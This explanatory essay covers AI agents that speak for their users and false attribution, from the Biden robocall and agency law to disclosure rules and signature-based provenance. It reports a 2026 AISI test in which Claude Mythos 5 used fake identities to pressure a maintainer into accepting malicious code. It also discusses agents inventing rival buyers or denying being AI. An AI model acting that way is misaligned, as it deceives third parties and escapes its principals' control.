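On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The calls appeared to come from the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former head of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign for Biden.

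A ban on false statements about the date or place of voting would have fitted this call poorly, because most of the message was advice. "Save your vote" wrongly suggests that people can't vote in both the primary and the general election, but anyone is free to advise Democrats to stay at home. The advice mattered because it seemed to come from Biden.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. He said he had wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI. His lawyer argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party hadn't approved it. The lawyer also argued that Kramer hadn't impersonated a candidate, because the message didn't give Biden's name and Biden hadn't entered that primary. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on all charges. Juries don't give reasons, but the argument about Biden's candidacy shows a weakness in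 any law that protects only candidates, since voters who recognised his voice were misled whether or not he had entered the primary.

Federal regulators had more success against Kramer. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for using a false caller ID, and Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The Commission also ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under robocall law, so callers generally need consent to use them. A federal judge entered judgment against Kramer in a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and several voters.

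The $6 million fine penalized a false source, but that source was Sullivan's phone number, not Biden's voice. Investigators could prove that the number was false without considering what the message meant or whether Biden was a candidate. An election law that covered only false sources would have given prosecutors little new, since New Hampshire already had an offence of impersonating a candidate. It might have helped if it had covered the use of any real person's voice to discourage voting. It couldn't have stopped the calls, which went out two days before the vote, and Biden won the primary anyway on write-in votes.

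## AI agents that speak for their users

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions for a user, including sending messages. Steve Kramer had no permission to use Joe Biden's voice, but someone who lets an agent write from her own account has given it permission to say something in her name. It is hard to work out how far that permission extends. Suppose a woman wants to sell her ten-year-old hatchback for $6,000. She gives an agent the car's service record and access to her messages, tells it to get a good price, and leaves for work. If a buyer asks when she last replaced the brakes and the agent answers, it is not obvious whether the answer counts as hers.

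### Authority to speak

Courts have handled cases about people who speak for others for centuries. In agency law, the *principal* is the person for whom someone else acts. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, set out the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The rules are easiest to understand if the seller asks a friend, rather than a program, to sell the car.

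The friend has *actual authority* to do whatever he reasonably believes she wants, judging by what she has told or shown him. If she said "anything over $5,500 is fine", he can accept $5,600 without calling her.

The seller's friend has *apparent authority* if the buyer reasonably believes that he may agree to something, and the seller did something to create that belief. Suppose she tells buyers that her friend is handling the sale but privately forbids him to go below $5,500. If he accepts $5,300, the sale binds her, because the buyer couldn't have known about the limit. The friend can't create this authority by claiming to have it. That is why a stranger who forges her signature can't normally commit her to anything.

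She can also later approve something he did without authority, which lawyers call *ratification*. If he promised to include a set of winter tyres and she takes the buyer's money knowing about the promise, she owes the tyres. If she didn't know, she can usually still refuse.

Agency law sometimes lets agents conceal whom they act for. A dealer may buy a car for a film star without mentioning her, for example to keep the seller from asking for more. The star is then an *undisclosed principal*, and the seller can hold both her and the dealer to the contract. But the seller can cancel if the dealer falsely says he is buying for himself and knows the seller would have refused to deal with the star.

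Anyone who makes a contract for someone else implicitly guarantees that he has the authority to make it. If the friend had no authority and the sale doesn't bind the seller, the friend must compensate the buyer himself, even if he sincerely thought he had the seller's permission.

### When the agent isn't a person

An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense. The commentary in the *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, incapable of being principals or agents. People can still form contracts through automated systems, even if no human reviews the terms, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted.

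Apparent authority and ratification are the easiest doctrines to apply to AI agents, because they depend on what the buyer believed and what the seller did. Actual authority is harder to apply because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court could instead ask what a sensible person would have taken the seller's instructions to allow. That test works well for "don't go below $5,500" but less well for "get a good price", which a friend would understand not to include lying.

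The guarantee of authority doesn't carry over to AI agents, because a program has no money and can't be sued. If the agent makes a promise that doesn't bind the seller, the buyer has no claim unless he can find one against the company that supplied the agent. For the same reason, the rule about undisclosed principals no longer lets the buyer sue the agent as well as the principal. Human agents also have a personal reason to stay within their instructions that a program lacks, because they may have to pay if they don't.

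### Spokespersons

Philosophers have asked a similar question about groups, because a company or a union can speak only through somebody. Kirk Ludwig (2014) argues that a spokesman's announcement counts as the group's because the members have accepted a rule that gives him this role. They all contribute to the announcement by accepting the rule, although only one of them speaks.

Jennifer Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) gives the spokesman more independence. On her account, a group asserts something when someone with the authority to convey it does so as the group's representative. The group can therefore assert something that no member has asserted or even considered. If a press officer announces that a factory is safe and it isn't, people accuse the company of lying, which suggests to Lackey that the company itself made the assertion.

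Lackey's and Ludwig's theories both require the principal to authorize the agent. A message about the car can therefore be the seller's even if she was asleep when the agent sent it, as long as it falls within the role she gave the agent. Lackey's account suits unreviewed messages better, since a press officer doesn't clear every sentence with the board. But Lackey also requires the spokesman to intend to convey something, and Ludwig requires him to understand his role. If AI agents can't form such intentions or understand their role, neither theory covers them without some adjustment.

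The adjustment may be small. People accept that an automatic out-of-office reply comes from the person who set it up, because she meant it to go out in her name. The car seller didn't choose the agent's words, but she decided that its answers about the car would count as hers. That gives buyers the assurance Richard Moran describes, because she is answerable for what the agent says about the service history even if she never typed it. But the agent can't apologize for her if she misses an appointment, because an apology has to be the person's own, as in the case of the mayor and the shopkeeper.

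### Five messages about a car

The table applies this to five things the agent might do.

| What the agent does | Is the source false? | Is the content false? | Who is wronged? | Who should answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sends a text that the seller has read and approved** | No | No | No one | The seller |
| **Writes "I replaced the brakes in March" without her review** | No, if she let it answer such questions | No, if the service record confirms it | No one | The seller |
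| **Promises six months' warranty on the gearbox** | Yes | A promise is neither true nor false | The buyer if nobody honours it, and the seller | The seller to the buyer, and perhaps the supplier to the seller |
| **Invents a rival buyer** | Only if she hadn't allowed it | Yes | The buyer, and the seller if she hadn't allowed it | The seller, and the supplier if its product lied unprompted |
| **Denies being an AI** | Only if she hadn't allowed it | Yes | The buyer, and the seller if she hadn't allowed it | Whoever caused the denial |

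The approved text is hers because she adopted it, as a mayor adopts a speech that an aide has drafted. The unreviewed answer is hers because she authorised the agent to give that kind of answer. Writing in the first person becomes a problem when the agent goes beyond the record. If it writes "I've always driven it gently", it attributes to her a memory she may not have, and the buyer will rely on it because only she could know. Even if the sentence is true, the agent guessed it, as the stranger guessed that the mayor was grateful to the bridge crew.

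English judges dealt with similar warranties when people sold horses through their servants. In *Brady v Todd* (1861), they held that a private owner who sends a servant to sell one horse doesn't authorise him to guarantee it. In *Howard v Sheward* (1866), they held that a horse dealer's servant does have that authority, even if the dealer has told him not to give a guarantee, because buyers expect dealers' men to give them. By analogy, a car dealership would find it hard to disown its agent's gearbox warranty, while a private seller who introduced the program as her assistant would have a decent defence.

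But she loses much of that defence if the agent writes as "I" from her own account. The buyer then thinks that she made the promise herself, rather than an assistant whose authority might be limited, and she set things up so that he would. Courts generally interpret contracts by what a reasonable person would take the other side's words to mean, so the better the agent imitates her, the harder it is for her to get out of its promises. A seller who wants to limit her agent's authority therefore has a selfish reason to tell buyers that it exists.

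"Someone has offered $6,200, so I need an answer tonight" is the worst of the five. It also attributes an offer to a person who doesn't exist. A human seller who writes this may be liable for deceit, as Massachusetts's highest court held in 1952 about a landlord who had allegedly used an invented offer to raise a tenant's rent. If her human agent writes it, she will often be liable for his fraud. But fraud requires someone to know that the statement is false. Here an AI agent wrote it without the seller's knowledge, and the law doesn't recognise a program as knowing anything. The buyer can probably still cancel the sale, since American contract law usually allows this after a material falsehood, even an innocent one. Damages will be harder to get unless he can show that the seller or the supplier was careless.

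Suppose a seller uses an AI agent to sell her car, and when the buyer asks whether he is talking to a bot, the agent answers, "No, it's me." If the seller authorised everything else the agent said, the price and the description of the car are still her statements. The denial is false content, because it misstates how she is communicating. But it comes close to false attribution here, because the buyer may accept a vague answer from an owner that he would have questioned from a machine.

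### Blaming the chatbot

Companies have tried to hold the program itself responsible for what it says. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

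In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to argue that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that a passenger has no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

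Rivers held Air Canada liable because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, without deciding that the chatbot had made a contract for the airline. That reasoning fits a business that can test its chatbot before releasing it, but it fits the car seller less well because she can't inspect the service she bought. Even so, she chose to use the agent and benefits from it, while the buyer had no part in that choice. It is fairer for her to bear the loss first and recover it from the supplier if she can.

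An agent can also invent speakers without being asked. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

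The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking, and they found no resulting real-world harm. They had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor forbidden it to. The speakers were invented, so only the maintainer had grounds to complain about the source. The accounts didn't speak for AISI, which had authorised none of this. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) treats the incident partly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't reliably act as intended. A human employee who did the same would be personally liable, but here only the people who ran the model and those who built it could be held responsible.

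### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

Amazon has been trying to make AI agents identify themselves to its store. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose built-in assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things on request. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Browsers normally send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. Perplexity had declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains.

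On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The judge thought the assistant probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's to use her account, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The courts suspended the order during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), so it never took effect.

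The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. The federal anti-hacking statute applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the customer was the one accessing Amazon. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop the shopping, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

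For now, the latest ruling settles who counts as the shopper under one statute, but not whether the software has to identify itself. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the assistant's actions, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 21 September, Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, having blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, the evening before. Amazon's objections to Muse include that it doesn't identify itself while browsing, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

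When a customer asks an assistant to make a purchase, the purchase is correctly attributed to her. Amazon objects to the means she used. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That comparison is reasonable for a company whose software visits the store millions of times. From the customer's side, the assistant looks more like a friend who helps her shop, and a rule that makes him identify himself is mainly useful to a shop that wants to turn him away. The appeals court leaned towards the customer's side when it wrote that the court order "would impair consumer choice".

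If the assistant is only a tool, though, the customer may be responsible for what it does. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users instead. Most of them have probably never read the terms their assistant is breaking.

### An agent in the group chat

An agent can avoid most of these problems by speaking under its own name. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an agent that Borges built for himself. Liv had its own picture and phone number, and a personality based partly on how Borges writes and jokes. It once phoned a restaurant to book a table for him and corrected the hostess when she misheard the name. Even if the hostess mistook Liv for a person, she still understood correctly that Borges wanted a table.

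Over two months, Borges also let Liv take part in WhatsApp and Signal groups with his friends, then interviewed twelve of the members. One friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. Because Borges created Liv and studied it among his friends, the study can't show how common such reactions are, but it suggests that people can treat an agent as a member of the group without mistaking it for its owner.

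Despite the openness about Liv, nobody had explained to the baby's mother that the photo could now go into a memory store that only Borges controlled. Borges and Gill conclude that agreeing to an agent's presence in a chat is different from agreeing to let it process everyone's messages. Giving an agent its own name also doesn't establish what it can commit its owner to. If Liv writes "Friday works for us", the friends can't tell from the name alone whether Borges has agreed.

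### Do models admit to being AI?

A buyer who suspects he is texting a machine can ask, but the answer depends heavily on the machine's instructions. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,000 text cases and 42,000 voice cases. Models given only a neutral instruction to be a helpful assistant often disclosed that they were AI when asked. They did so much less often when given a role to play, such as a woman called Jane, and almost never when ordered not to say they were AI. Disclosure rates also differed between companies, and between text and speech.

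In an earlier test, Diep (2025) gave professional roles to 16 models that anyone can download and asked them about their expertise. About a third of the first answers from models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they came from an AI, compared with fewer than 4% from models playing a neurosurgeon.

Disclosure is weakest when a model is playing a role, and the car seller's agent has been given one by the instruction "answer my messages as me." Gausen and colleagues want developers to build models that disclose they are AI when asked, because a business can easily leave a label off its website and a phone call can't display one. They say a model must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully because the question is about identity, but may answer "Are you my girlfriend?" in character because that question is about a role. This distinction protects people who enjoy role-play, but it isn't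 designed for a buyer who asks, "Are you the owner?" He wants to know who is writing to him, but a model could treat his question as one about its role and say yes.

### Duties to disclose

California and the European Union both require some disclosure, but for different reasons.

| | California's bot law | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|
| **In force since** | 1 July 2019 | 2 August 2026 |
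| **Who must comply** | Whoever uses the bot | The company that provides the AI system |
| **What triggers the duty** | Using a bot online to encourage a sale or influence a vote, with intent to mislead people about its artificial identity and deceive them about the content | Providing a system meant to interact directly with people |
| **Main way out** | A clear and conspicuous disclosure | It is obvious that the system is AI, or the law authorises its use against crime |

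California's law prohibits passing a bot off as human only when someone does it to deceive people about the content. If the seller's agent denies being an AI but describes the car accurately, the seller probably hasn't broken the law. The case against her is stronger for the invented rival buyer, provided that she intended the deception. The law also defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or nearly all automated, so a seller who writes half of the messages herself may not be using one. Since 1 January 2026, a separate California law has required companion chatbots to carry a notice that they are not human whenever a reasonable person would otherwise think they were.

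The European duty applies whatever the agent says. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. This covers an agent that answers buyers on its own, but probably not a program that drafts a text for the seller to read and send, because the seller is then the one interacting with the buyer. Another part of Article 50 similarly exempts published text on matters of public interest from labelling if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither California nor the EU requires the agent to disclose whom it speaks for or what it may agree to.

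Developers have their own rules. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when a business has given it another name and personality. It should also be honest with the other side in a negotiation, though it doesn't represent their interests. Those rules would forbid both the denial and the invented rival. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from presenting its models' output as human-generated. Read literally, that could cover a text that the seller approved word for word, if she implied she had written it. Google's policy is closer to the real concern, because it forbids claims of sole human authorship only when they are meant to deceive. But a company's policy doesn't give the buyer grounds to sue, and as Gausen and colleagues found, instructions to a model can override its usual candour.

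### The case against labelling everything

Labeling every message that AI helped to produce, as some people want, would add little when the user has approved the text, and it would seriously harm some honest people. In a 2019 study by Xueming Luo and colleagues, a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as experienced staff, but telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. If labels were required, a seller who uses AI because her English is poor might get less for the same car, and a patient who speaks through a clone of her lost voice would have to reveal her illness on every call.

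The same experiment also supports the other side, since it shows that customers care whether they are talking to a machine. They may be prejudiced, or they may sensibly distrust a machine that can keep trying to persuade them indefinitely. Either way, a company that hides its use of a machine is making a decision for them. That is a good argument for telling people who ask, and for telling everyone when an agent phones strangers to sell something, but not for disclosing that an AI corrected someone's spelling.

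Enforcement has drawbacks too. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warned in 2019 that a duty to label bots could force anonymous writers to prove they are human by revealing who they are, which would threaten the kind of anonymity Margaret McIntyre relied on for her leaflets. Scammers will ignore the duty, and once labels are common, an unlabelled message will look more trustworthy than it should. People also stop noticing labels they see all day.

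A label can even leave the buyer worse off. OpenAI won the *Walters* case partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A seller who adds "this assistant may be inaccurate" to every message could try the same argument when the buyer asks her to honour the gearbox warranty. A warning would not have made Air Canada's chatbot more accurate, but it might have weakened Moffatt's case.

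A rule that agents must never deny being AI to someone who sincerely asks avoids most of these objections. It places little burden on honest users and doesn't affect the approved text or the patient with the cloned voice. But the buyer of a used car needs something more specific, such as "I'm the owner's assistant. I can agree a price down to a limit she has set, but only she can offer a warranty." He then knows that he is dealing with the agent rather than the owner, and when he should insist on hearing from her. He still has to trust that the agent's statement is true, unless it comes with a delegation credential, a signed record of what the owner has allowed the agent to do.

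## Technical proof of who is speaking

Several technical methods now let people check where a message came from without judging whether it is true, and nearly all of them rely on digital signatures. For example, someone buying a hatchback can check a delegation credential, which shows whom an agent is authorized to speak for, without knowing anything about cars.

### How a digital signature works

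Suppose the mayor starts signing her emails. Her software makes a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. She keeps the *private key* secret and puts the *public key* on the city's website. Each email then goes through three steps.

1. Her email program runs the text through a *hash function*, which turns a message of any length into a short number. Changing a single letter gives a different number.
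2. The program combines that number with her private key to calculate the signature, and attaches it.
3. A resident's program hashes the email it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

RSA, a widely used method, does this with powers and remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. If the email hashes to 4, the mayor's program calculates 4⁷, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is her signature. The resident's program calculates 16³, which is 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone had changed "noon" to "midnight", the email would hash to a different number and the check would fail. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so real keys are hundreds of digits long.

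Suppose residents receive a digitally signed email in the mayor's name that says "The river bridge will close at noon today." A valid signature shows that whoever signed the email had the private key, and that nobody has changed the text since. It doesn't show that the mayor signed it herself, since a thief or an aide could have used her key, or that the bridge will close, since she could sign a lie. Residents need to get her public key from somewhere a forger doesn't control, or they may be checking a forger's signature against the forger's own key. The mayor should also include the date in the text she signs, because anyone who saved the email could send it again a month later.

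Signatures also make it harder to disown real messages. If the mayor signs her internal emails as well as her announcements, reporters could check a leaked email without knowing who leaked it.

### Two identities in one token

If the car seller gives her agent her password, the agent appears to be her on the website where she advertises the car. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a technical standard for login systems, calls this impersonation even when the user has agreed to it, because the service has no way to distinguish the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, points out that services often log the agent's actions as the user's, so nobody can then tell which of them did what.

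An *on-behalf-of token* identifies both the agent and the seller. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, the agent sends a login server its own credential and the token the seller received when she logged in. The server checks both and issues a new token, which it normally signs. For the car sale, the new token might contain these fields.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **iss** (issuer) | login.example | The server that issued the token |
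| **sub** (subject) | The seller | The user who delegated |
| **act** (actor) | Her sales agent | The software that is acting for her |
| **aud** (audience) | carmarket.example | The service the token is meant for |
| **scope** | read_messages send_messages | What the agent may do |
| **exp** (expiry) | 6 p.m. today | When the token stops working |

The website would refuse a request to change her bank details, which is outside the scope, or to send a message at seven. It can also record that the agent wrote a message on her behalf. The buyer doesn't see the token, though, so he learns about the agent only if the website displays that information.

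A thief who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires, which is why the tokens in Jones and colleagues' examples last between a minute and an hour. The seller can revoke the token by telling the login server. But the website may keep accepting the token until it expires unless it checks with the server or gets a notice from it.

Agents that click through websites in a browser, as Perplexity's assistant does on Amazon, bypass all this. Under one proposal, Web Bot Auth, they would sign their web requests. The signature would show a shop which company's software was visiting, but not what the customer had allowed it to do.

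### When one agent hires another

Suppose the sales agent asks a scheduling agent to arrange viewings. The login server can issue a new token in which the seller is still the subject, the scheduling agent is the current actor, and the sales agent is listed inside the actor field as an earlier actor. The new token should allow less than the old one, perhaps only reading the seller's calendar and proposing times.

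The standard doesn't require this narrowing. *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that recording a chain of agents is different from reducing what each one may do. Jones and colleagues' standard also requires services to ignore the earlier agents when deciding whether to allow a request, so the chain is only a record.

South describes two ways to narrow permissions. Agents can go back to the login server each time, which is slower but keeps control in one place. Alternatively, some token formats let an agent add restrictions itself and pass the token on without contacting anyone. But if the seller then cancels the sales agent's access, there is no clear way to cancel the tokens that agent has already passed on. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token, so that a late cancellation does less damage.

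*AGENTCAP* (2026), a design from November, has each agent sign each delegation it makes. Before acting on a request, the service checks that every link back to the original grant has a valid signature, narrows the permissions and has not been revoked. One bad link invalidates the chain. Such systems are still new. In April, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that a service could verify cryptographically.

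### Defining impersonation and authorisation

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give formal definitions of both terms. Their example is AgentX, a trading bot that belongs to Alice. Every agent has a unique identifier, *v*, tied to its own key, and signs its requests with a signature, *σ*. In slightly simplified notation, someone impersonates AgentX if:

*checkProof(v, σ) = true, and owner(v) ≠ AgentX*

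Under this definition, the signature is valid for the identifier, but the identifier belongs to someone other than AgentX. The definition leaves out the claim to be AgentX, which would make the message a false attribution. Read literally, it covers a rival bot that honestly signs under its own name. It also misses someone who has stolen AgentX's key, because the thief's signature is valid and the identifier is AgentX's. Ramil and colleagues prove that an impostor has almost no chance of passing as AgentX, but they assume the impostor doesn't have the key.

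Their definition of authorisation works better. AgentX may take action *p* for Alice at time *t* only if all of these are true:

1. Alice owns AgentX.
2. She has delegated *p* to it for a period from *start* to *end*.
3. *start ≤ t ≤ end*.
4. She hasn't revoked the delegation.

In the example, Alice lets a bot called AgentX make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. On day 15 the bot responds suspiciously slowly, which may mean that someone has tampered with it, so she revokes its permission while a $50,000 trade is pending. The system keeps its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that grows by one block every 12 seconds, and large trades have to wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. Alice sends her revocation five blocks after the trade, and it becomes final 20 blocks later. This stops the trade after 25 blocks, well before the wait ends. If she had waited until block 50, it might have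 been too late.

But an agent can meet all four conditions and still say something its user never meant. If the seller has allowed her agent to message buyers until six, a message it sends at noon promising a gearbox warranty is authorised. The permission covers a type of action, and promising a warranty is technically the same type of action as sending a greeting. *Bounded Agents* gives a similar example, in which an agent allowed to read documents and send email can leak a confidential file by doing both. The seller's agent could likewise read in her messages that she needs money by Friday and tell the buyer.

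Payment systems can be stricter. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs her general instruction and can then sign the particular basket of goods. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that a hash ties these signed approvals to the contents of the transaction, so the agent can't swap the goods afterwards. The seller could approve every message in the same way, but then the agent might save her little work. South also warns that people who get too many approval requests start accepting them without reading. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent answer routine questions and have the seller approve only promises.

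### Labels on pictures and recordings

Cameras, editing programs and AI generators can attach a signed record to a file of how it was made and edited. The main system is Content Credentials, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Microsoft co-founded the group, and its report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a valid record doesn't prove that the content is true. Viewers still have to decide whether to trust whoever signed the record.

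If the mayor's office signed its videos, viewers could detect an altered copy passed off as the original. Signing helps much less when a stranger clones the mayor's voice with software that adds no label. Labels that mark content as AI-generated don't identify the speaker.

Websites often lose or ignore the labels. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), reporters posted a labelled AI video on eight platforms, all of which removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers the video was synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. The same month, the news site Indicator found that five platforms had correctly labelled only 169 of 516 AI posts. Indicator repeated the test in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of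 105 images.

A surviving label can also be wrong. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* how Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature as valid. Another tool showed it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA leaves checking for revoked certificates optional to protect users' privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a photo from a Google phone without invalidating the photo's signature.

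Genuine files can fail the check too. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. Young and colleagues add that attackers can make authentic recordings look synthetic, which would help a politician disown one.

### Proof that someone is human

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way for people to show that they are human without saying who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes a system with a user, an issuer and the online service the user wants to use. The issuer checks that she is a real person and gives her a credential. She can then show the service that she has a valid credential, without identifying herself, by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement without revealing anything else.

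World, one company that offers this, scans people's irises with a device called Orb. Proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). World also launched tools for banks and AI agents in October, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

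These credentials work best against crowds of invented people. If the Federal Communications Commission had accepted one comment per credential, and nobody could get two credentials, the student behind most of the fictitious net neutrality comments could have sent only one. The marketing firms would have needed millions of real people to take part. But a lobbyist with his own credential could still sign a neighbour's name, because the credential doesn't contain a name. He could also pay people to lend him their credentials.

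The table shows whether each method would expose the problem in six cases.

| | Signed message | On-behalf-of token | Media label | Proof of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A stranger's email in the mayor's name** | Yes, if residents know she always signs | No | No | No |
| **An altered copy of the mayor's signed video** | Yes | No | Yes, if the platform keeps it | No |
| **An agent that logs in as its user** | No | Yes, to the service | No | Sometimes |
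| **Thousands of comments from invented people** | No, because one person can make many keys | No | No | Mostly |
| **An invented quotation in a real newspaper** | No | No | No | No |
| **A warranty the seller never meant to give** | No | No | No | No |

The newspaper can sign its article, but that proves only that the newspaper published it. To prove that the quote is hers, the quoted person would have to sign her own words, and people don't sign what they say in interviews.

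### When unsigned messages look suspicious

A forger can leave a message unsigned. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a media credential as evidence when it is present and "silent when absent". *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that people will keep stripping labels unless viewers treat a missing label as suspicious, and that this would require labels on both genuine and synthetic content.

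The more consistently a person signs their messages, the more suspicious people should be of an unsigned one in that person's name. Suppose residents get 1,000 emails in the mayor's name, of which 950 are genuine and 50 are unsigned forgeries. If she signs half of her genuine emails, 475 of them are unsigned, and fewer than one in ten unsigned emails is forged. If she signs 98%, only 19 genuine emails are unsigned, and almost three-quarters of the unsigned ones are forged. Signing therefore protects residents well only if she almost always does it, but they will then probably ignore the 19 genuine emails she forgot to sign.

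The same suspicion could harm people who have good reason to stay anonymous. Someone who films police misconduct may remove the signed record because it shows when and where she was standing, and viewers may then dismiss the video as fake. Arosha Bandara, a researcher at the Open University, described to the Post a "potential dystopia" in which people mistrust all video and photography until someone authenticates it. Young and colleagues also worry that genuine media could lose credibility because it has no credentials.

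Signing doesn't have to reveal a legal name. Hamilton, Jay and Madison could have signed every "Publius" essay with one key, showing readers that the essays came from the same source without revealing who wrote them. A proof-of-human credential would let a leafleteer like Margaret McIntyre show that she was a real person without giving her name. But she would need an issuer she trusted, and someone who refuses an iris scan or lives far from an Orb couldn't get World's credential. South warns that the records that make agents accountable can also be used to track their users from site to site, and that websites may come to restrict any agent that doesn't identify itself.

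Much of this harm is avoidable if people are suspicious only of unsigned messages attributed to someone who normally signs. An unsigned email in the mayor's name should then worry residents, but an unsigned leaflet from "a concerned taxpayer" shouldn't, because it isn't attributed to anyone who normally signs. The rule is harder on leakers and witnesses. If the mayor signs only her public announcements, a genuine internal email will look like a forgery, and the employee who leaked it may have to come forward to prove it is real.
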